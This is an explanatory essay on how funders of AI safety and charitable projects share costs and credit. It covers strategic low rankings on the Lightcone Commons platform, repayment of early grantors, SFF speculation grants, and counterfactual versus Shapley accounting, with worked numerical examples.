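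Like SFF's evaluators, a funder on the platform can save money by ranking a project lower than it deserves. In the case where A has $10 million and B has $5 million, B pays $83,333 if both are honest. Suppose B puts the lab near the bottom of its order. A's money then reaches the lab first and covers the full $100,000 that A favours, leaving B to pay only the last $50,000. The lab still gets $150,000, but B saves $33,333 at A's expense.

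A could save more by leaving the lab out of its order. B would then pay the full $150,000, and A would keep its $66,667. If A values its own next project at 6 units per dollar and B's at 3, it would gain 200,000 units. If A valued both projects at 6, it would gain nothing.

Lightcone Commons makes this kind of gaming easier to notice because, by default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see evaluators' funding orders. An evaluator who praises a lab in discussion and then ranks it fortieth will have to explain why. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders send through them, so an evaluator whom a funder no longer trusts to direct $1 million loses $20,000.

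The round ends only when every funder has approved its final grants. Until then, whenever one funder changes its budget or order, the others can respond. In the example, A would see its bill for the lab rise from $66,667 to $100,000 and could cut its own contribution. If the changes repeat in a cycle, Habryka plans to arrange a compromise or, as a last resort, remove a funder. Once the grants are final, funders have two months to send the money, and Lightcone Commons bars any funder that misses the deadline from all later rounds.

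These checks can't separate a strategic low ranking from an honest one. They can even help a funder that wants to save money, because if it sees that others rank the lab near the top, it knows it can safely rank the lab low. Moving last lets funders catch evaluators who game the system, but it also gives funders the best information about what everyone else will pay.

When Habryka announced the platform in July 2026, he expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Manifund's November bulletin put the total at about $45 million. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on the round. The larger total suggests that funders found the terms acceptable, but it is not evidence that they ranked projects honestly. One way to test their honesty would be to compare each funder's ranking before and after it saw what the others planned to fund.

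### Repaying whoever pays first

A lab that needs money before the next round depends on someone who will pay early. Under a top-up policy, other funders subtract the early grant from what they give and keep the savings at that person's expense. Lightcone Commons instead returns the savings to the direct grantor who paid early, out of the first money the next round awards to the project.

Suppose a direct grantor values a project at 10 per dollar and their own next-best grant at 7. They think there is an 80% chance that the round would fund the project anyway, and they value the other funders' next-best use at only 3. Without repayment, a dollar paid early is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4, which is less than 7, so the grantor should leave the project to the round. With repayment, the freed dollar goes back to the grantor's own next-best grant. The early dollar is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8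 × 7 = 7.6, which is more than 7, so the grantor should pay now, and the project gets its money months sooner.

With repayment, the grantor doesn't need to estimate how likely the others are to pay. Paying early is better for any project the grantor values above their own next-best grant. The displacement rate is the same as before, but *w* is now the value of the grantor's own next-best use of the money.

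Repayment also lets a grantor make more grants from a small budget. A grantor who starts with $100,000 and gets all of it back after each quarterly round can make $400,000 of early grants in a year. One who gets back half each time can never make more than $200,000 of grants in total. Grantors therefore have a reason to choose projects that the evaluators are likely to approve, which may not be the unusual projects that most need an early supporter. To weaken this incentive, *Lightcone Commons* encourages funders to partly repay grants that almost succeeded in the round and to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices turn out well.

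For this to work, evaluators have to judge how much the project originally needed. Suppose a lab needs $60,000 and has received $20,000 early. If evaluators subtract the early money and award only $40,000, the grantor still takes the first $20,000 of that, and the lab ends up with $40,000 instead of $60,000.

The rule also covers only money awarded on the platform. If Coefficient Giving funds the lab before the round and subtracts the early grant from its own, the evaluators may decide that the lab needs nothing more, in which case the grantor gets nothing back. SFF's speculation grantors were in a similar position when Open Philanthropy subtracted their $200,000.

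In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) rounds, speculation grants count towards the amount the main round recommends. If the speculation grant is smaller than the recommendation, SFF pays the difference. If it is larger, the grantee keeps it and gets nothing more from the round. For example, the round for the second half of 2023 recommended $410,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which had already been awarded a $250,000 speculation grant, so SFF had $160,000 left to pay.

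SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, received a speculation grant of $885,000 and kept all of it, although recommendations from the main round and Lightspeed Grants totalled only about $346,000. Under Lightcone's rule, SERI MATS would also have kept the money, but the grantor would have got back only that amount and had about $539,000 less for later grants.

A project with a small early grant ends up with the same total under SFF's system as under Lightcone's. SFF's deduction saves money for the round's funders, while Lightcone's repayment restores the grantor's budget. This difference matters less at SFF than it would between independent funders, because Tallinn has provided most of the money for both kinds of grant. According to Habryka, SFF also reviews speculation grants afterwards, so grantors still have a reason to choose well.

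SFF treated Lightspeed Grants similarly in 2023. Tallinn was the largest funder of both, and many projects had applied to both. Lightspeed settled its amounts first. SFF then chose a total for each applicant and recommended the part Lightspeed hadn't covered. Timaeus, for example, got $29,400 through Lightspeed and $426,000 through SFF. Each Lightspeed dollar could therefore displace an SFF dollar, but most of the displaced money went back to Tallinn.

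Early grantors sometimes value a project much more than later evaluators do. In that 2023 round, speculation grants and a separate $1 million grant from Tallinn to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exceeded the final recommendations by $2.51 million, about 12% of the $21.29 million total. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported an excess of $0.59 million on $34.33 million in recommendations.

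SFF has also used speculation grants to decide which applications its evaluators consider, although evaluators can now add others. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had been led to expect the money. He guessed that this delayed roughly $3 million to $10 million, and said it finally persuaded him to build a new platform, Lightcone Commons. Projects there don't need an early grant to be considered by evaluators. Lightcone Commons limited direct grants in its first round, but hopes that in later rounds most successful applicants will get at least part of their money within two weeks of applying.

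## How counterfactual and Shapley accounting treat displaced money

Grantmakers tell their donors what their grants achieved, and donors use those claims to decide whom to support next. When two funders would each have paid for the same lab, it isn't obvious how much credit either can claim for the lab's work. Counterfactual accounting credits a funder only with the difference its money made. Shapley accounting, which comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games in which players can cooperate, divides the whole achievement among everyone who could have contributed.

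### The formula for two funders

Let V(A) be the value of what would happen if A were the only funder, V(B) the same for B, and V(A,B) the value with both. If A joins first, it adds V(A). If A joins after B, it adds V(A,B) − V(B). A's Shapley value is the average of these:

A's Shapley value = ½[V(A) + V(A,B) − V(B)]

A's counterfactual value is V(A,B) − V(B), so the Shapley value lies halfway between A's counterfactual value and what A would have achieved alone.

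Suppose A and B have the same values and can each afford one project. The best project is a lab worth 10, and the next best is worth 6. Either funder alone would pay for the lab and achieve 10. Together they achieve 16. Each funder's counterfactual value is 6, because without it the other would still have funded the lab and only the second project would have gone unfunded. These values add up to 12, 4 less than the funders achieved together. Each funder's Shapley value is ½(10 + 16 − 10) = 8, and the two add up to 16.

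Now suppose the lab can achieve nothing without money from both funders. Each funder has a counterfactual value of 10, so their values add up to 20 for a project worth 10. Each has a Shapley value of 5.

GiveWell's magic-pill example has the same problem of double counting. The charity and the government save 1,000 lives together, and the government alone would have saved 250. Under counterfactual accounting, the charity saved 750 lives and the government saved 1,000, since nobody would have distributed the pills without the government. The Shapley values are 375 for the charity and 625 for the government, whose share is larger because its money would have saved lives even without the charity.

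Shapley accounting also softens the penalty for displacement. A dollar from A is worth (1 − *d*)*v* + *dw* by counterfactual accounting. If A's dollar would also have been worth *v* at the lab without B, A's Shapley value per dollar is:

*v* − ½*d*(*v* − *w*)

The counterfactual formula subtracts *d*(*v* − *w*), and Shapley accounting subtracts half as much. The table uses *v* = 10 and *w* = 6, and counts A's dollar plus any of B's money that moves in response.

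| Displacement rate | Total value | Counterfactual value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = −0.5 | 15 | A 12, B 5 | A 11, B 4 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 13 | A 8, B 3 | A 9, B 4 |
| *d* = 1 | 16 | A 6, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

For GiveWell's malaria grants in Burkina Faso, a Shapley calculation with GiveWell's own inputs would reduce the value of a dollar by about 21%, instead of 43%. The grants' estimated value would be higher, but they would protect no more children than before.

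With more than two funders, the calculation needs a value for every possible group. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, give the general formula. For *n* funders, where *C* is any group that excludes A and |*C*| is its size:

A's Shapley value = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [V(*C* with A) − V(*C*)]

The fraction with the factorials is the chance that exactly the funders in *C* arrive before A, if every order is equally likely. With ten funders there are 512 possible groups *C*, and someone has to guess what each group would have done on its own. Counterfactual accounting needs only one guess, about what the other nine would have done without A.

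### Choosing a grant by the credit it earns

In the earlier example, either funder A or funder B can pay for the lab. A will certainly fund it unless B does, and B has found another project, worth 7, that A couldn't fund. If B funds that project, the total value is 17. If B pays for the lab, A funds its next-best project and the total is 16.

By counterfactual reasoning, B compares 7 with 6 and leaves the lab to A, which is the right choice. If B instead wanted as much Shapley credit as possible, it would compare the 7 it could get alone at the other project with its share of the credit for the lab and A's next project, which is 8. B would then fund the lab, and the world would be 1 unit worse off.

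B can avoid this mistake by calculating its Shapley value for the whole situation under each option. If B were the only funder, it would pay for the lab, so V(B) is 10 either way. B's Shapley value is ½(10 + 17 − 10) = 8.5 if it funds the other project and 8 if it funds the lab, so it should choose the other project.

This calculation ranks B's choices in the same order as the totals, as long as V(A) and V(B) stay fixed. Raising the total by 1 raises B's credit by a half, or by 1/*n* if there are *n* funders. B needs the totals, 17 and 16, to calculate its credit, so it can choose by comparing them directly.

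A critic made a similar argument in the discussion under Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. Manheim had argued that altruists who count only their counterfactual impact end up trying to get others to spend money, when they should cooperate to do the most good. The critic replied that funders who maximise their own Shapley values might do fully redundant work for the credit. Maximising the sum of everyone's Shapley values avoids this, but that sum is the total value, which funders can maximise without first dividing it among themselves. Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but complained that telling funders to model counterfactuals better amounts to telling them to "get the correct answer".

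A funder that compares projects by its share of the credit can also pass over one that needs its money. If GiveWell's imaginary charity compares the 714 lives it could save with vaccines with its 375-life share of the pill programme, it will choose the vaccines, although the pills would save more lives in total. The comparison fails because the 375 figure is calculated as if the charity could do nothing without the government. If V(charity) is 714, the charity's Shapley value is 732 with the pills and 714 with the vaccines, so it should buy the pills.

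The philosopher Derek Parfit described both errors in the 1980s with stories about trapped miners. In one, four people standing on a platform can save 100 miners. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people on your own. A quarter of the credit for the miners is 25 lives, which seems better than ten, but if you stay, the ten people die and no additional miners are saved. The fifth person is like a second funder who would pay for a project if you didn't.

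*Shapley Values II* (Sempere 2020) argues that Shapley values handle this case correctly. With Sempere's inputs, your Shapley value is 28 lives if you leave and 26 if you stay. Commenting on Manheim's post, tobycrisford cited Parfit's stories as cases where Shapley values would predictably make things worse. Both can be right, because a quarter of the credit for one rescue is a different quantity from your Shapley value for the whole situation. Funders are more likely to calculate the first, which is misleading, because an evaluation normally covers a single grant.

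### When each funder counts on the other

Counterfactual reasoning worked for B because A really was going to fund the lab. Suppose A has also found a project worth 7 that only it can fund, and neither funder has told the other. Each assumes the other will pay for the lab, so each thinks its own grant to the lab would only free the other's money for something worth 6. Both fund their private projects instead. The lab gets nothing and the total is 14, when it could have been 17.

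Each funder's arithmetic is correct, but their two predictions can't both be true. If B thinks there is a probability *p* that A will pay, B's grant to the lab is worth 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 4*p*, which is more than 7 if *p* is below 75%. B should therefore leave the lab to A only if it has fairly good evidence that A will pay. The funders could also tell each other about their private projects, and then one would pay for the lab and the other wouldn't.

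In reply to Manheim, tobycrisford argues that people with the same goals can talk, work out which set of actions does the most good, and carry it out without calculating anyone's share. In a game of chicken between funders who want different things, talking may not be enough.

tobycrisford gave an example that shows how both methods can go wrong. Suppose three funders can each pay for a separate attempt at the same problem. Each attempt costs 2 and has a 50% chance of success, and solving the problem is worth 8 however many attempts succeed. One attempt or two gives an expected net value of 2, while three gives 1. If each funder assumes that the other two will go ahead, it expects its own attempt to add 1 and cost 2, so all three drop out and the net value is zero. But if all three go ahead, each has a Shapley value of one third after costs. A funder that joins whenever its credit is positive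 will join, and one attempt too many goes ahead.

tobycrisford had at first overestimated the Shapley values, and another commenter, Vasco Grilo, corrected the calculation. Grilo added that a positive Shapley value only means that joining beats doing nothing. A funder should compare the credit per dollar, about 1.17 here, with what it could earn elsewhere. This might persuade one of the three to leave, but it might equally persuade all of them, since they all see the same 1.17.

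Even funders who care only about the total value of what they fund can settle on a poor allocation. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) studies agents that each choose one task from a list, where a second agent on the same task adds nothing. Its examples come from engineering, such as drones watching the edge of a wildfire. The paper finds that even if every agent tries to maximise the total, the group can settle on an arrangement worth half as much as the best one.

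Suppose A can fund either of two labs, each worth 10, while B's rules allow it to fund only the first. If A funds the first lab, B keeps its money and the total is 10. B can't raise the total by funding the same lab, and A can't raise it by switching labs if B still gives nothing. But if A switched and B funded the first lab, the total would be 20. A would see this if it predicted B's response. Its grant to the first lab displaces all of B's money, which B has no other use for, so in the formula for displaced grants *d* is 1, *w* is 0, and the grant is worth nothing.

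Splitting credit equally among everyone who pays would also get the funders out of this trap. B would pay for the first lab to claim half the credit, A's credit would fall from 10 to 5, and A would move to the second lab, where it could get the full 10. But if the second lab were worth only 4 and either funder could support either lab, both would stay at the first lab for a credit of 5 each, and the total value would be 10 instead of 14. A funder that used counterfactual value would move to the second lab, because a second payment to the first lab adds nothing.

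Gopalakrishnan (2013) explains that in models of this kind, rewarding agents by either counterfactual or Shapley value guarantees that some stable arrangement exists, but only the Shapley rewards add up to the total value. A stable arrangement can still be worse than the best one. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, if agents know only which tasks they can choose and how many others chose the same task, any reward rule that always keeps the best arrangement stable can guarantee no more than half of the best possible total. Telling agents roughly how valuable the best neglected task is raises the guarantee to about 63%. A public list of the best projects that still lack money would give funders similar information.

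### Commitments that other funders have already made

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested combining the two methods, in a comment that Sempere quotes and answers. Suppose a project costs $2,000 and is worth 15, another funder has already paid $1,000 towards it, and you have $1,000 that could instead buy something worth 10. Your half of the credit for the shared project would be 7.5, so if you looked only at credit, you would choose the alternative and waste the other funder's payment. Ord would treat that payment as a fact about the world, like the price of computing, and use Shapley values only for funders whose decisions are still "live". A funder who hasn't paid yet but is sure to do so, perhaps for family reasons, wouldn't count as live either.

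On this view, a donor should reason counterfactually about a grant that Coefficient Giving has already made. If Coefficient Giving is still deciding, the donor's plans might affect its decision, and the two could discuss who should pay.

Sempere objects that this rewards whoever commits first. If you always take other people's commitments as given, I could commit my money to a half-funded project I like and leave you to complete it instead of funding something better. Funders who expected this would race to commit. Sempere prefers decision theories in which you choose the best general policy and stick to it, even after the other person has acted. A funder with such a policy might refuse to complete the project, so that nobody gains by trying this. The refusal would sometimes waste the other funder's $1,000, which matters if they were acting in good faith.

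Manheim makes a less exotic version of the argument. Large funders meet the same partners every year, so they are rarely the last to move, even when everyone else has committed for the current round. If A always leaves B to pay, B will notice and change its plans. But A can include that future response when it estimates its counterfactual value, as GiveWell tried to do for its malaria grants. Predicting the response is difficult, and a Shapley calculation doesn't make it easier.

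Manheim used GiveWell as an example of the uncooperative attitude, because GiveWell values a grant less when the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative might give less in response. That seems unfair, because the deduction is large only when GiveWell thinks those funders would move their money to something much less valuable. A fully cooperative funder with the same beliefs would also want to keep that money in the malaria programme.

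### Sempere's analysis of GiveWell's compromise

So far A and B have agreed about the value of every project. If they disagree, there is no single V(A,B) to divide. GiveWell faced this problem in 2014, when a donor wanted the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative to raise more than GiveWell wanted it to. GiveWell offset half of the donor's $1 million. Sempere asks whether half was fair, using rounded targets of $6 million for GiveWell and $8 million for the donor.

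Sempere uses an equivalent form of the two-player formula, in which each side gets credit for what it could have achieved alone plus half of what the two gain by cooperating. Sempere first assumes that the donor's outside option is worth nothing, as if the donor would have had no idea where to give without GiveWell's research. All the good done by the donor's $1 million is then a gain from cooperation, and each side gets credit for half of it.

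The two sides can then trade their credit. The donor gives a dollar to the charity and gets half the credit. With the next dollar, the donor can either give again or buy GiveWell's half of the credit for the first one. Buying is better, because each further dollar to the charity does a little less good. GiveWell passes the money to GiveDirectly, which it prefers at this point. Repeating these two steps until the money runs out sends $500,000 to each charity, so half of the donor's gift is offset, as it was under GiveWell's compromise.

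If the donor could have done something useful alone, the gain from cooperation is smaller and the donor should keep more of the benefit. GiveWell's equal split may therefore have given the donor too little. In Sempere's example, GiveWell has $10 million and the donor has $1 million. A dollar to GiveDirectly is worth 1 to both. A dollar to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative is worth 2 to both until the charity has $10 million, after which it is worth 0.5 to GiveWell but still 2 to the donor. Without GiveWell's research, the donor would have picked a mediocre charity where a dollar is worth 0.1 to GiveWell and 0.2 to the donor.

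If the donor gives $*X* million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, GiveWell would sell its half of the credit for *X*/4 − 0.05, and the donor would pay up to *X* − 0.1. Sempere sets the price halfway between these, at 5*X*/8 − 0.075. The gift and the price must add up to the donor's $1 million, so *X* is about 0.66. The charity gets $660,000 and GiveDirectly gets $340,000, which makes *d* about 0.34 for the donor's gift.

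Only a small part of this shift comes from the donor's outside option, and the rest comes from the price. If the mediocre charity were worth nothing to either side, the same pricing rule would still give the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative about $615,000. In the simpler case, Sempere assumed that for each dollar given, the donor pays a dollar for GiveWell's half of the credit. In the longer example, the price depends on how much each side wants the trade. So an equal split requires a particular price as well as a worthless outside option.

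The donor's real outside option is also unclear. GiveWell had already published its research, and the donor could have made the full $1 million count by keeping the gift secret. Compared with that, the donor gained nothing from the compromise except GiveWell's goodwill and a clear conscience. If GiveWell had used secrecy as the baseline, it would have had to let the gift count in full, and every other donor could then have demanded the same by threatening secrecy. Sempere acknowledges that the analysis leaves out public relations and how funders show each other that they are acting in good faith.

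### How many funders are there?

Sempere treats GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as a single agent to keep the calculation manageable, but this can change the result. Suppose an outside donor and Good Ventures could each fund a project worth 10, and extra money has no other use. The total value is 10 whether one or both of them fund it, so each gets a Shapley credit of 5.

Now suppose Good Ventures' money can reach the project either directly or through Coefficient Giving, and we count each route as a separate player that could pay for the whole project. There are now three players, and each gets a credit of 3.33. Good Ventures' two routes together get 6.67, although Good Ventures has no more money than before and the project is the same.

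If instead Coefficient Giving has to recommend the grant and Good Ventures has to approve it, neither can fund the project without the other. Each then adds something only if it joins after the other and before the outside donor. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each gets a credit of 1.67.

| How we count Good Ventures' side | Outside donor's credit | Good Ventures' side's credit |
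|---|---|---|
| One player | 5 | 5 |
| Two players, either of which can pay | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Two players who must both agree | 6.67 | 3.33 |

Each row can be justified. For an ordinary AI safety grant, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures usually act together, which suggests counting them as one player. But in 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding areas that Coefficient Giving's staff still wanted to support, so both had to agree to fund those projects. Moskovitz's money can also reach a lab through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where other people evaluate the application. If SFF accepts a lab that Coefficient Giving rejected, his money can still fund it, which is closer to two players who can each act alone.

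Counterfactual accounting avoids this problem. The outside donor's counterfactual value is zero in every row, because Good Ventures' money would have paid for the project anyway. A donor still needs to know who would have paid, but doesn't have to decide whether to count that funder as one organisation or two.

The number of players matters less if freed money has a good use. If the next-best project is worth 6, the outside donor and Good Ventures each get 8 in credit when we count Good Ventures as one player. If we count two bodies that can each spend the same Good Ventures budget, those two together get 8.67. That is a gain of 0.67, compared with 1.67 when freed money was useless.

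Han and colleagues studied this as a form of cheating in markets that pay people for data according to their Shapley values. A seller can submit the same data under two names and may get more in total, even though the copy adds nothing once the buyer has the original. They proved that the Shapley value doesn't prevent this when players have diminishing returns, meaning that each adds less as the group grows. Funders who can replace each other are in much the same position, although a foundation that divides its grantmaking among several arms usually does so for reasons other than credit.

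They compare the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages what a player adds to every possible group of the other players, weighting each group equally. In the three-player case where anyone can pay, each player adds 10 to the empty group and nothing to the other three, so each gets 2.5. Good Ventures' two bodies get 5 between them, the same as when we counted them as one player. But the outside donor's credit falls from 5 to 2.5, and the credits now add up to 7.5 for a project worth 10.

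Sempere argues that no method can have every property we might want. The Shapley value is the only method whose shares add up to the total, that treats identical players equally, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and gives consistent results when separate projects are combined. But its results change when players split or merge, so any method that avoids this must lack at least one of those four properties. Adding up to the total may matter most for an AI safety funder's annual report, since donors will compare several funders' claims, but it matters much less when a funder is choosing its next grant.

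### Credit for a funder who never paid

Suppose A pays for a project worth 10, and B, who would have paid if A hadn't, spends nothing. If B's money has no other use, Shapley accounting gives B half the credit. With ten willing funders, the one that pays gets a credit of 1 and the nine that spend nothing share the other 9, even though the method is meant to reward cooperation.

Sempere lists a related problem, "protection against parasites". One person hears about a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and calls a friend who provides all of it. Another calls a friend and splits the money and work equally with them. If the project needed both the caller and the friend in each case, the Shapley value gives the two callers the same credit. Sempere would prefer a method that gave more credit to the caller who shared the money and work. In AI safety, someone who forwards a lab's proposal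 to a foundation could claim as much credit as the foundation, if the foundation would not otherwise have heard of the lab.

Counterfactual accounting improves on Shapley accounting by giving the bystanders no credit, but it also gives none to the funder that paid. If all ten funders reported their counterfactual value, the total would be zero even though the project was funded. A grantmaker whose salary budget depends on such reports would have a reason to avoid good projects that other funders also like, even when somebody has to pay for them. Shapley accounting gives the funder that paid some credit, but no more than it would have received if another funder had paid instead.

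Counterfactual accounting already credits B for the insurance that a willing second funder provides. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A will fail to pay, perhaps because its own donor goes bankrupt, as the FTX Future Fund's did. B's readiness to step in then raises the project's expected value from 9 to 10, and counterfactual accounting credits B with that increase of 1. B's Shapley value is 5.5, but most of that still comes from what B could have done without A, so the insurance defends only a small part of it.

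Willingness to fund is also easy to claim and hard to check. A foundation could say that it would have funded every successful lab of the past five years, which would entitle it to a share of the credit for all of them under Shapley accounting. Few foundations record what they would have done if another grant had fallen through. Lightcone Commons is an exception because funders there have to rank projects. A high ranking can oblige them to pay part of the cost, so they can't claim to support every lab without risking having to pay.
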